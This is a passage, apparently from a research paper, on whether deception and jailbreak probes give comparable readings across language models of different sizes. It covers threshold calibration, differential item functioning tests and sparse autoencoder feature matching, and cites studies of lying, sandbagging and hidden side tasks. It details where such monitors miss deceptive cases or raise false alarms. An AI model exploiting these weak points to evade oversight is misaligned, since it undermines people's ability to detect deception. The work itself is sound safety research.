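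To find out how severe a case has to be before the probe catches it, we look for the construct value η* at which the expected reading equals the threshold. A case with this value has an even chance of being above it:

τ + λη* = τ + 2.326σ, so η* = 2.326σ/λ

The intercept cancels, so setting a separate threshold for each model corrects a constant shift. The ratio σ/λ does not cancel, so η* is still 1.16 in the small model and 0.73 in the large one. Even with equal false-alarm rates, the probe catches milder cases in the large model.

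If a threshold doesn't mean the same in both models, comparing how often each triggers an alarm can be misleading. Suppose the construct value is 1 in a tenth of each model's cases and 0 in the rest. The probe flags 4.6% of all cases in the small model and 9.0% in the large one. The large model appears to misbehave about twice as often, even though both misbehave at the same rate.

Other ways of choosing the thresholds have their own costs. In the table, each cell gives the small model first.

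| What the thresholds equalise | Thresholds | η* | False alarms at η = 0 | Flagged at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.20 / 0.50 | 0.8% / 5.5% | 34% / 95% |
| False alarms | 1.16 / 1.56 | 1.16 / 0.73 | 1% / 1% | 37% / 81% |
| Detection at η = 1 | 0.36 / 1.36 | 0.36 / 0.60 | 24% / 2.8% | 90% / 90% |
| Severity | 1.16 / 2.26 | 1.16 / 1.16 | 1% / 0.01% | 37% / 30% |

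No choice of thresholds equalises every column, because the noise is larger relative to the loading in the small model. To equalise severity, a researcher also needs an anchor to establish which readings in the two models correspond to the same construct value.

The thresholds that catch the same share of lies in both models depend on which lies the researcher uses to set them. In their study of preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the share of lies to catch and set thresholds accordingly for detectors in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors separated lies told on instruction from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but for spontaneous lies the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.72. A threshold that catches 90% of a mixture of the two would probably miss a much larger share of the spontaneous lies than of the instructed ones.

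Equalising false alarms assumes that ordinary chat is equally harmless in both models. Suppose the large model tells more white lies in everyday conversation, so the construct averages 0.3 in its ordinary chat instead of 0. Its threshold then rises from 1.56 to 2.04, and η* from 0.73 to 1.03. The calibration treats a true difference between the models as part of the intercept.

### How easily thresholds fail

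The way researchers compute a percentile can greatly change a probe's measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who developed the Apollo probe, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing dataset at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found that the released code did not compute the threshold as described. An answer's score is the average of the probe's readings on its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages. The code instead pooled the token readings from all the answers and took the 99th percentile of those. After the correction, detection fell to 73.2%.

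A possible reason is that pooling gives long answers more weight. For example, a dataset might contain 98 answers of 300 tokens each and two answers of five tokens with unusually high readings. The two short answers are 2% of the answers, so they set the 99th percentile of the averages. But they contribute only 10 of the 29,410 tokens, so they barely affect the pooled percentile, which can be much lower. This replication changed only the rule for setting the threshold, so it doesn't compare models or domains.

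Most of the other evidence compares domains within one model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It applied the direction and threshold from each domain to every other domain, for 380 ordered pairs. The direction carried over well, with an average AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.952 within a domain, but the threshold did not. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. Some of this spread must be sampling noise, because the domains had only 16 to 100 test pairs each.

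Averaging accuracy over domains hid the problem. With a threshold halfway between the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but accuracy in the worst cases was 0.556, close to guessing. Sadhu and colleagues also refitted the direction in 11 other models with up to 72 billion parameters, where the average AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.964. They tested whether thresholds transfer only in the 1-billion-parameter model, so the stable AUROC is little evidence of whether thresholds behave alike at different sizes.

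Curated prompts are a poor guide to how often a detector will raise false alarms on real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of the users' prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe did so on 12.4% to 19.8%.

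The false alarms are better explained by the choice of prompts than by the small calibration sample. Both detectors had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts had lower readings than real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and MTK thresholds set on equally few real prompts gave fewer false alarms. The comparison is between domains and was repeated in four models.

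Alpman and Altun changed both the domain and the model, so we can compare the two effects. They set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. False alarms rose to 31% for probes transferred from another model and to 27% for probes trained in the target model itself, so most of the increase came from the change of domain.

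A change of domain can also make a probe worse at separating the two classes, as well as shifting the intercept. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests in each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and set each model's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860, which would not have happened if every reading had risen by the same amount. Thresholds refitted on such pairs still left an average error rate of 23–33%. Schwarz compares sets of requests and does not isolate the effect of model size.

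Direct comparisons between models are rarer. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity, not a probe. After calibration, the guardrail raised no alerts on 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Equal false-alarm rates on one kind of text therefore do not guarantee equal rates on another, because a change of text can affect the rate more for one model than for the other.

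### Recalibrating in each model

If the domain causes most of the trouble, the obvious fix is to recalibrate on the right kind of text. Alpman and Altun set thresholds on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and got about 5% false alarms on the other half. Because the prompts were split at random, even a score unrelated to harm would do the same, so this result is not evidence for the probes. The probes differed in how many harmful requests they caught. The target model's own difference-of-averages probe caught 86.0%, a transferred probe of the same type caught 81.1%, and a transferred logistic probe caught only 50.7%.

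Tehabsim and colleagues also recalibrated their detectors on real prompts. The table gives the results for MTK, including SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request.

| Model | False alarms, curated threshold | False alarms, recalibrated | AUROC on SAA | SAA caught | Average caught, 12 attack families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 23.6% | 5.4% | 0.942 | 11.4% | 57.0% |
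| Llama-3 8B | 11.6% | 3.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2% | 4.8% | 0.981 | 100% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.2% | 4.2% | 0.850 | 2.6% | 55.4% |

Recalibration brought false alarms close to 5% in all four models, yet MTK caught every SAA prompt in Mistral and almost none in Llama-3. But over 50 random seeds, which changed the reference examples among other things, detection of SAA in Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of about 30%. In Llama-2, allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% would have raised detection from 11.4% to 100%, because the readings for these attacks were just below the threshold. The models differ in family rather than size, but the results show that detection rates can differ widely even when false-alarm rates are nearly equal.

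Calibrating on ordinary chat can also put the threshold in the wrong place for detecting lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to lie about a hidden behaviour, retrained their probes in each model, and again set the thresholds to give 1% false alarms on Alpaca. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes both had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, but their median balanced accuracies were 0.52 and 0.65. If the readings were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo probe did little better than chance because its threshold was badly placed.

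Sometimes researchers set the threshold on the test data. In SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on the negative steps. This allows a fair comparison of detectors at the same false-positive rate, but that rate is 1% by construction. The results therefore cannot show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept the rate near 1%, or done so equally well in small and large models.

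### Guarantees from conformal methods

A threshold set on a limited sample gives only roughly the intended false-alarm rate. Conformal methods use ranks to guarantee an upper limit on the average rate. Suppose a researcher has readings for 99 harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest reading. A new harmless case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1%. This limit applies to the average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give a threshold with a much higher false-alarm rate.

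Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that limits the risk of an unlucky sample making the threshold too low. Suppose the false-alarm rate should be at most α and the threshold is the highest of m harmless readings. The threshold is too low only if all m readings fall below the level that a share α of harmless cases exceed, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability below 5% requires 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm rate, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, and 299 for a 1% rate. For the 1% limit to hold in two models at once with 95% confidence, 368 cases in each are enough.

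These numbers are easy to reach with simple prompts but can be hard to reach with agents, because many steps belong to one task and are not independent. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so the rule set no threshold.

Differences in the number of steps also make models harder to compare. If a probe has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. A small model that needs twice as many steps for the same task would trigger more false alarms per task, even at the same rate per step.

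The guarantee also covers only the kind of cases used for calibration, so it may no longer hold when the domain changes. In AgentDojo, a benchmark where injected instructions try to hijack an agent, Gao's thresholds for 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases when its threshold was set for 5%. These results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters. Conformal bounds account for the uncertainty of a small sample, but they don't make a threshold correspond to the same severity in different models.

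### Subtracting the shift

The difference between a probe's readings on the filled-in replies "No." and "Yes.", which Hollinsworth and colleagues call a contrast score, removes a constant shift without a separate calibration set. Write η for whether the filled-in reply is false (1) or true (0), and c for whatever the context adds to both readings. Each reading is then τ + c + λη plus noise, and the contrast is

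λ(η_No − η_Yes) + noise

The expected contrast no longer depends on τ or c. In the two-model example, it is 1 in the small model and 1.6 in the large one for an agent with something to hide, and −1 and −1.6 for an honest agent. Zero is now halfway between the two groups in both models, whatever their intercepts.

The subtraction leaves the loadings unchanged, so a contrast of 1 still means something different in each model. It also combines the noise of two readings. If the two noises are independent, the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and a threshold of zero flags 7.9% of honest agents in the small model and 1.2% in the large one. The noises may well be strongly correlated for two replies to the same transcript, in which case much of the noise cancels. The contrast is less noisy than a single reading if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

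A shift that affects only one of the two replies does not cancel out. Suppose the probe in the large model scores "No." 0.3 higher than "Yes." regardless of which is true, perhaps because denials were more often false in the training data. The expected contrasts become 1.9 and −1.3, and zero is no longer halfway between them. The results also depend on how specific the question is. In BashArena, where episodes are long, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because less specific questions produced false positives. Contrast scores also change what the probe measures, from the truth of the model's own statement to the truth of a reply that the researchers wrote for the model.

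## Differential item functioning: indicators that behave differently in one model

When a scalar test fails, at least one intercept differs between the models, but the overall chi-square does not show which indicator it belongs to. Psychologists look for that indicator by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). An indicator has DIF if cases with the same level of the construct have different expected scores on it in the two groups. For example, one wording of a follow-up question might give higher readings in a large model than in a small one, even on transcripts where both models lie to the same degree.

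A probe can flag cases more often in one model than in the other without showing DIF. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, the ordinary difference between groups. Suppose that, after a certain follow-up question, a probe flags 10% of the cases that are low on the construct, 50% of those in the middle and 80% of those that are high in both models. The small model has 300 low, 200 middle and 100 high cases, and the large model has 100, 200 and 300. The probe then flags 35% of all cases in the small model and 58% in the large one. The whole gap is impact, because cases at the same level of the construct have the same chance of being flagged in either model.

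### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if the difference between the two groups' expected readings is the same at every level of the construct. In the factor model, this happens when the intercepts differ and the loadings are equal. If the loadings differ, the difference in expected readings changes with the construct, and the DIF is non-uniform. With intercepts of 0 and loadings of 1 and 1.6, the expected readings are equal at a construct value of 0 but differ by 0.6 at 1 and by 1.2 at 2.

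This correspondence is exact for expected readings but not for flags, which also depend on the noise. Suppose both models have an intercept of 0, a loading of 1 and a threshold of 1, but the noise standard deviation is 1 in the small model and 0.5 in the large one. At a construct value of 0, the probe flags 15.9% of cases in the small model and 2.3% in the large one. At a value of 2, it flags 84.1% and 97.7%. A test on the flags would show non-uniform DIF even though the indicator passes the scalar test.

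### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines several two-by-two tables into one estimate of how strongly two yes-or-no variables are related. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses its use for finding biased test questions. The procedure compares a reference group, here the small model, with a focal group, here the large one.

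The researcher first sorts the cases into strata using a matching score, which stands in for the construct. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) divides the reference group's scores into ten equal bins and places the focal group's cases in the same bins. The example in the table uses only three strata, each with 200 cases from each model.

| Stratum | Flagged, small model | Flagged, large model | Small flagged × large not flagged | Large flagged × small not flagged |
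|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40 | 20 × 160 = 3,200 | 40 × 180 = 7,200 |
| Middle | 100 | 130 | 100 × 70 = 7,000 | 130 × 100 = 13,000 |
| High | 160 | 180 | 160 × 20 = 3,200 | 180 × 40 = 7,200 |

The next step is to divide each product by the number of cases in its stratum, add up each column, and take the ratio of the two sums. All the strata here have 400 cases, so the division makes no difference:

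α = 13,400 / 27,400 ≈ 0.49

α is the common odds ratio. Within a stratum, the odds of a flag in the small model are about half those in the large one. Without DIF, α would be close to 1.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, converts the odds ratio to a measure called delta:

delta = −2.35 ln α = −2.35 × (−0.715) ≈ 1.68

A positive value means that the focal group gets more flags than matched cases in the reference group. ETS sorts the results into three classes:

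- A, negligible: delta is below 1 in absolute value, or does not differ significantly from zero.
- B, intermediate: everything between A and C.
- C, large: delta is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.

The standard error of delta in the example is 0.34, so 1.68 is 2.0 standard errors above 1, which puts the question in class C. With half as many cases in every cell, delta would still be 1.68, but its standard error would be 0.48. Delta would then be only 1.4 standard errors above 1, and the question would fall into class B. The classes require a minimum effect as well as significance, so a trivial difference does not count as DIF even with 20,000 transcripts.

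Some DIF is normal even in carefully written tests. Maeda and Lu examined 42,176 questions from American school tests, whose writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias. About 6% had at least intermediate DIF between boys and girls, with almost equal numbers favoring each group. There is no comparable baseline for probe indicators.

The Mantel–Haenszel test also requires a threshold to turn readings into flags. A researcher can avoid this by comparing average readings directly, using a method that Maeda and Lu apply to questions with more than two possible scores. We take the difference between the groups' averages in each stratum, weight it by the share of the focal group's cases in that stratum, add the results, and divide by the pooled standard deviation. If the large model's average readings are higher by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three equally large strata, and the standard deviation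 is 1, the effect is 0.30. The usual cut-offs are 0.17 for intermediate and 0.25 for large DIF.

*Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection and effect size* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014) found in simulations that the Mantel–Haenszel test detects uniform DIF more often than a likelihood-ratio test based on a full response model. But the Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose the probe flags 20, 100 and 180 cases in the small model's three strata and 60, 100 and 140 in the large model's. The large model's higher count in the low stratum cancels its lower count in the high one, so α is exactly 1 and delta is 0.

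### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can test for both kinds of DIF. Write s for the matching score and g for the group (0 for the small model, 1 for the large one):

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

The researcher fits this equation three times, first with s alone, then with the group term β₂ added, and finally with the interaction β₃ added. If the group term improves the fit, matched cases have different odds of a flag in the two models, which is uniform DIF. If the interaction improves it further, the slopes differ between the two models, which is non-uniform DIF.

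For the data in the table, with the strata coded −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is 0.71, an odds ratio of 2.0, which agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel result (1/0.49 ≈ 2.0). Adding the group term improves the chi-square for fit by 24.6, and adding the interaction improves it by only 0.1. An improvement of more than 3.8 is significant at the 5% level, so only the group term is significant and the DIF is uniform. In the example where delta was 0, the group term is also 0, but the interaction coefficient β₃ is −1.35, and adding the interaction improves the chi-square by about 52.

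### The circle in matching

Both methods need a matching score that is free of DIF. In a school test, the matching score is usually the total score on all the questions, including the one under study. If some of the other questions are biased, the methods will match the wrong cases.

Suppose four follow-up questions have equal loadings and equal noise, and cases from the two models are matched on their average reading. If the first question's intercept is 0.6 higher in the large model, it raises the average there by 0.15. Among matched cases, the first question then appears 0.45 too high in the large model and the other three appear 0.15 too low, so the faulty question is easy to spot.

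If three of the four intercepts are 0.6 higher, the average rises by 0.45. The three shifted questions then appear 0.15 too high and the unshifted one appears 0.45 too low, so the test flags the wrong question. If two questions shift, one pair appears 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low, and we can't tell from the readings which pair shifted.

Purification is the standard attempt to break this circle. The researcher tests every indicator, drops those with DIF from the matching score, and repeats the process until the set no longer changes. *Differential Item Functioning* describes the lordif algorithm, which combines this procedure with logistic regression for ordered scores. In the first example, purification removes the faulty question and the remaining three match the cases correctly. In the second, it removes the sound question, and the three shifted ones then agree perfectly. Purification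 therefore relies on most indicators being sound. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) studied it in simulations in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF* and warn that it does not always make the results more accurate.

Leaving the indicator under study out of the matching score creates a bias when the two models differ on the construct. Suppose the construct averages 0 in the small model and 1 in the large one, and 60% of the variance in the matching score in each model comes from the construct. The best estimate of a case's construct value then lies 60% of the way from its model's average to its observed score. For an observed score of 0.5, that gives 0.3 in the small model and 0.7 in the large one. Cases matched on that score still differ by an estimated 0.4 on the construct, so a sound indicator will appear to have DIF.

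Including the indicator removes this bias if all the indicators have equal loadings and noise, but some bias can remain if the loadings are unequal. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, explains that Holland and Thayer proved a similar result for yes-or-no questions under the Rasch model, in which all questions discriminate equally well. This bias is a more serious problem for probes than for school tests because a score based on three or four follow-up questions is usually noisier than one based on forty test questions.

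Researchers can skip the search if they have a good reason to trust an anchor. For probes, a matching criterion that does not depend on any reading is often more convincing. Researchers could ask both models about the facts each transcript contradicts, keep only the transcripts where both answer correctly, and match those by the number of facts they contradict. Both models would process the same transcripts, so their true averages should be close, which also reduces the bias from a noisy matching score.

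For answers that the models write themselves, researchers could match on the strength of a model's belief, measured by how often it repeats the same answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only questions with ten identical answers out of ten, but a DIF study could group questions into strata with, say, six, eight and ten matching answers.

An outside criterion can have DIF too. Cooney and colleagues point out that demonstrating a model's hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only verify lies that some method already detects. If a large model's written reasoning reveals its beliefs more often than a small model's does, using that reasoning to match cases between the two models would pair cases that are not alike.

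### The wording of a follow-up question

No published study appears to have tested a probe's indicators for DIF between models of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from changing the follow-up question.

Hollinsworth and colleagues took probe readings on the same SHADE-Arena transcripts after each of three questions, which asked about actions against the user's intent, anything the user had not asked for, and a hidden side task. In Qwen3.5 2B, the AUROC of a single probe varied by up to 0.33 depending on the question. In the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, it varied by at most 0.06. The largest variation was 0.16 in Nemotron-3 Nano and 0.12 in Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, so larger models can also be sensitive to wording.

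The questions mostly kept the same ranking. The one about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe. The models differed most in how much the choice of question mattered.

This pattern suggests that the indicators are less interchangeable in small models, but the AUROC differences of 0.33 and 0.06 exaggerate the contrast. Under the normal model used earlier to explain AUROC, the separation between the classes, λΔη/σ, is √2 times the normal quantile of AUROC. A rise from 0.50 to 0.83 adds 1.35 to the separation, and a rise from 0.92 to 0.98 adds 0.92. The first rise is therefore about one and a half times the second in separation, though more than five times the second in AUROC. The 2-billion-parameter model also began the side task in few episodes, so its AUROCs are less certain.

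AUROC also cannot detect uniform DIF, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the AUROC unchanged. The small variation in large models therefore does not show that the questions have equal intercepts.

In BashArena, the wording of the question mattered even in the largest models. Asking about a hidden side task instead of unrequested actions raised the linear probe's AUROC in Kimi K3 by 0.12, twice as much as in SHADE-Arena. The two probes that combine many tokens and layers had AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.99 in Kimi K3 with all three questions. So some of what looks like a property of the model may come from the probe or the task.

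The three questions also differ in meaning. An agent with no hidden task can still do something unrequested through clumsiness, and weak agents probably do this more often. A DIF test might therefore flag the question about unrequested actions, even though the question would be correctly measuring a second construct. Maeda and Lu reached a similar conclusion about school tests, where many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover.

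Cooney and colleagues trained three versions of their Did-You-Lie probe in about 30 models. One version asked whether the model had lied in its last message, one whether it had been honest, and one whether its answer was truthful. Everything else about the method stayed the same. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the question about lying and 0.79 for each of the other two, but the order varied between models:

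| Model | "Lie" | "Honest" | "Truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The question about lying did better in only about half of the models. In the Gemma 4 family, "truthful" was the best wording in the smallest model and the worst in the largest. With roughly 5,000 test samples, differences of one or two hundredths could easily be noise, but the difference of 0.14 in DeepSeek-V3.2 is too large to be noise.

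Hollinsworth and colleagues found that wording matters mainly in small models, but Cooney and colleagues found the widest gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the largest models they tested. The studies' designs may explain the disagreement. Hollinsworth and colleagues used one probe for all three questions, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe and set a new threshold for each question, so their results mix the effect of wording with differences in training and calibration.

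Cooney and colleagues also asked 11 questions about underperforming on tests to ordinary models with no known training to do so. The construct should be zero in all of these models, but Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six questions and Llama 3.3 70B on three. Gemma 3 27B and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, never confessed. Eleven questions are too few to separate the two Llama models reliably, and these are written answers, not probe readings, but they illustrate how the same question can have a different baseline in different models.

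### DIF in translated benchmarks

Formal DIF tests exist for benchmarks, the question sets used to evaluate language models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions become harder or easier in translation. The groups are languages, and the test-takers are about 100 language models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The questions came from MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in seven.

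Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF with the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(θ − b), where θ is a model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model may be weaker overall in Swahili than in English, and this should not count as DIF. To separate overall weakness from DIF, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors. They tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to those anchors.

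On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the Global MMLU questions had significant DIF relative to English. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds units in MGSM and 1.50 in Global MMLU. These are large effects, since an ETS delta of 1.5 corresponds to a shift of only 0.64. Some of the average shift must be estimation error, because only about 100 models answered each question.

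The anchors were chosen from the data under test, so a bias common to all of them could go undetected. If translation had made them all harder by the same amount, their ranking could have stayed the same, and the shift would have looked like lower ability.

Dhar and colleagues also tried models that let questions differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability and plays much the same role as a loading. In MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings. Discrimination was too unstable for them to choose anchors, so they could not test it for DIF. This instability also casts some doubt on the difficulty results, because the Rasch model assumes equal discrimination, and a change in discrimination may therefore appear as a change in difficulty.

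The study shows that the same questions do not guarantee the same measurement, even after a correction for overall ability. It did not directly address model size. Small and large models could be compared in a similar way, but benchmarks have few test-takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers to eight safety benchmarks from 192 models with 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They fitted one set of difficulties and discriminations per benchmark, which assumes that each question behaves the same way in small and large models.

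Splitting those models by size would leave about 96 in each group, but Maeda and Lu recommend hundreds or thousands of test-takers. Even with all the models together, the estimates needed statistical priors to stay stable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the AdvBench benchmark without priors on two random halves of the models, the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Probe studies do not have this shortage because each model supplies thousands of cases.

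### Detectors that recognise the model

DIF means that the group affects a score even when the level of the construct is the same. In an extreme case, the score reflects little except the group. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports such a case in detectors of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The detectors were classifiers trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content and style, and not on the activations of the model that wrote the text.

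The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. They had learned to identify which model wrote a text, and could also distinguish between honest texts from two different models.

Lin and colleagues found a related fault in trusted monitoring, where one language model rates how suspicious another's output looks. The monitor confused wrong answers with deceptive ones, and its suspicion ratings correlated at −0.66 with correctness. A small model that makes more honest mistakes would therefore look more deceptive than a large one. Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on pairs of texts from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking whether a detector can tell apart honest texts written by different models.

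A probe trained and tested within a single model cannot use the model's identity as a shortcut, but it can use who wrote the text if most of the lies come from one source. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem in FIBS. In the transcript families where a model wrote its own final answer, they added answers it had not written, so that a probe could not rely on whether the model was the writer.

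Comparing honest texts is also useful when the readings come from two models. In the earlier example, with intercepts of 0 and 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the readings on honest texts alone would distinguish the large model from the small one with an AUROC of 0.71. If a researcher pooled the two models' readings and most of the lies came from the large model, the difference in intercepts would look like successful lie detection.

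## Sparse autoencoder features in models of different sizes

Researchers who use probes choose the property in advance and can run the same follow-up tests on both models. Sparse autoencoders give each model its own dictionary of features, so feature 512 in the small model does not correspond to feature 512 in the large one. Until someone matches the features, the two models have no indicators in common, and researchers can't test for invariance.

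### What invariance means for a feature

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector is the direction that the feature contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. In the simplest design, a feature's activation on a token is

a = max(0, e·h + b)

so the feature stays silent until the sum rises above zero. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The width of a dictionary is its number of features, usually many times the length of h.

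Configural invariance requires a matched feature in each model that responds to the same concept. Metric invariance also requires the feature's activation to rise at the same rate as the concept gets stronger, and scalar invariance requires the activation to stay at zero up to the same concept strength. Suppose a concept has strength c, and the feature's activation is max(0, 2c − 1) in the small model and max(0, 2c − 1.6) in the large one. The slopes are equal, but the activation rises above zero at a strength of 0.5 in the small model and 0.8 in the large one. A transcript in which the concept has strength 0.7 therefore gives an activation of 0.4 in the small model and zero in the large one.

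In a TopK dictionary, the level at which a feature becomes active also depends on the rest of the text, because a weak feature drops out when k others are stronger. A deception feature could therefore be inactive in the large model just because more features there are stronger than it. Autoencoders also usually keep decoder vectors at length one, so feature activations are in the same units as the model's own activations, and researchers need a common reference point before they can compare slopes between models.

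### Matching features

One way to match features across models is to correlate their activations on the same text. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same tokens through two models and paired each feature in one with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. This works for models of any width, but their version requires both models to use the same tokenizer. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a feature whose activations are twice as large in one model can still correlate perfectly with its partner.

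Rare features are hard to match this way. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for their Gemma models. If two unrelated features each fire on two of those tokens and have one token in common, their correlation is about 0.5. A deception feature might fire on very few tokens of ordinary web text, or on none.

Researchers can also compare features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. If the features come from different models, researchers first need an affine map from one activation space to the other. Such maps reproduce strong directions better than weak ones, so a feature in a weak direction may seem to have no counterpart only because the map reproduced it poorly. The usual threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach this threshold, but two directions that only just reach it are still far from identical. If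 one encoder vector points along a concept and another of equal length has a cosine of 0.7 with it, the second responds only 0.7 times as strongly to the concept.

Matching features by correlation or by cosine similarity selects the pairs that look invariant. Suppose 1,000 features in a small model have counterparts in a large one, but only 300 of the counterparts behave the same way. The other 700 respond more weakly or fire later. Late firing lowers the correlation, and a different direction lowers the cosine similarity, so a strict filter discards many of the 700. An invariance test on the remaining pairs could then give excellent results even though less than a third of the features are invariant.

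Matching features on one set of texts and testing them on another removes the pairs that matched by chance, but it doesn't remove the bias from studying only features that match. It is safer to pick the features in each model separately, by how well they detect a labelled concept, and then check whether they agree across the models. Researchers should also report how many features they left unmatched.

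### How a dictionary can create a difference

A wide dictionary often has several specific features where a narrow one has a single general feature. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can easily look like an effect of model size because larger models often get wider dictionaries. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used 16 features per activation dimension, which gave 8,192 features in Pythia-70M and 16,384 in Pythia-410M. Equal widths would also affect the comparison, since the larger model would then have fewer features per dimension.

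Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a small and a large model represent deception identically. The small model's dictionary has one deception feature, which fires with an activation of 2 on all 100. The large model's wider dictionary has one feature for false statements and another for concealment, and each fires with an activation of 2 on a different 50 of those 100.

| | Small model's feature | One matched feature in the large model | Both large-model features added |
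|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Average activation on deceptive transcripts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with the small model's feature | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

One-to-one matching pairs the small model's feature with only one of the large model's two, and a correlation of 0.69 would look like a good match. The researcher would conclude that the large model deceives half as often, or that the loading has halved. The unmatched feature would seem unique to the large model. A wider dictionary trained on the small model could produce the same halving, so training one is a useful check.

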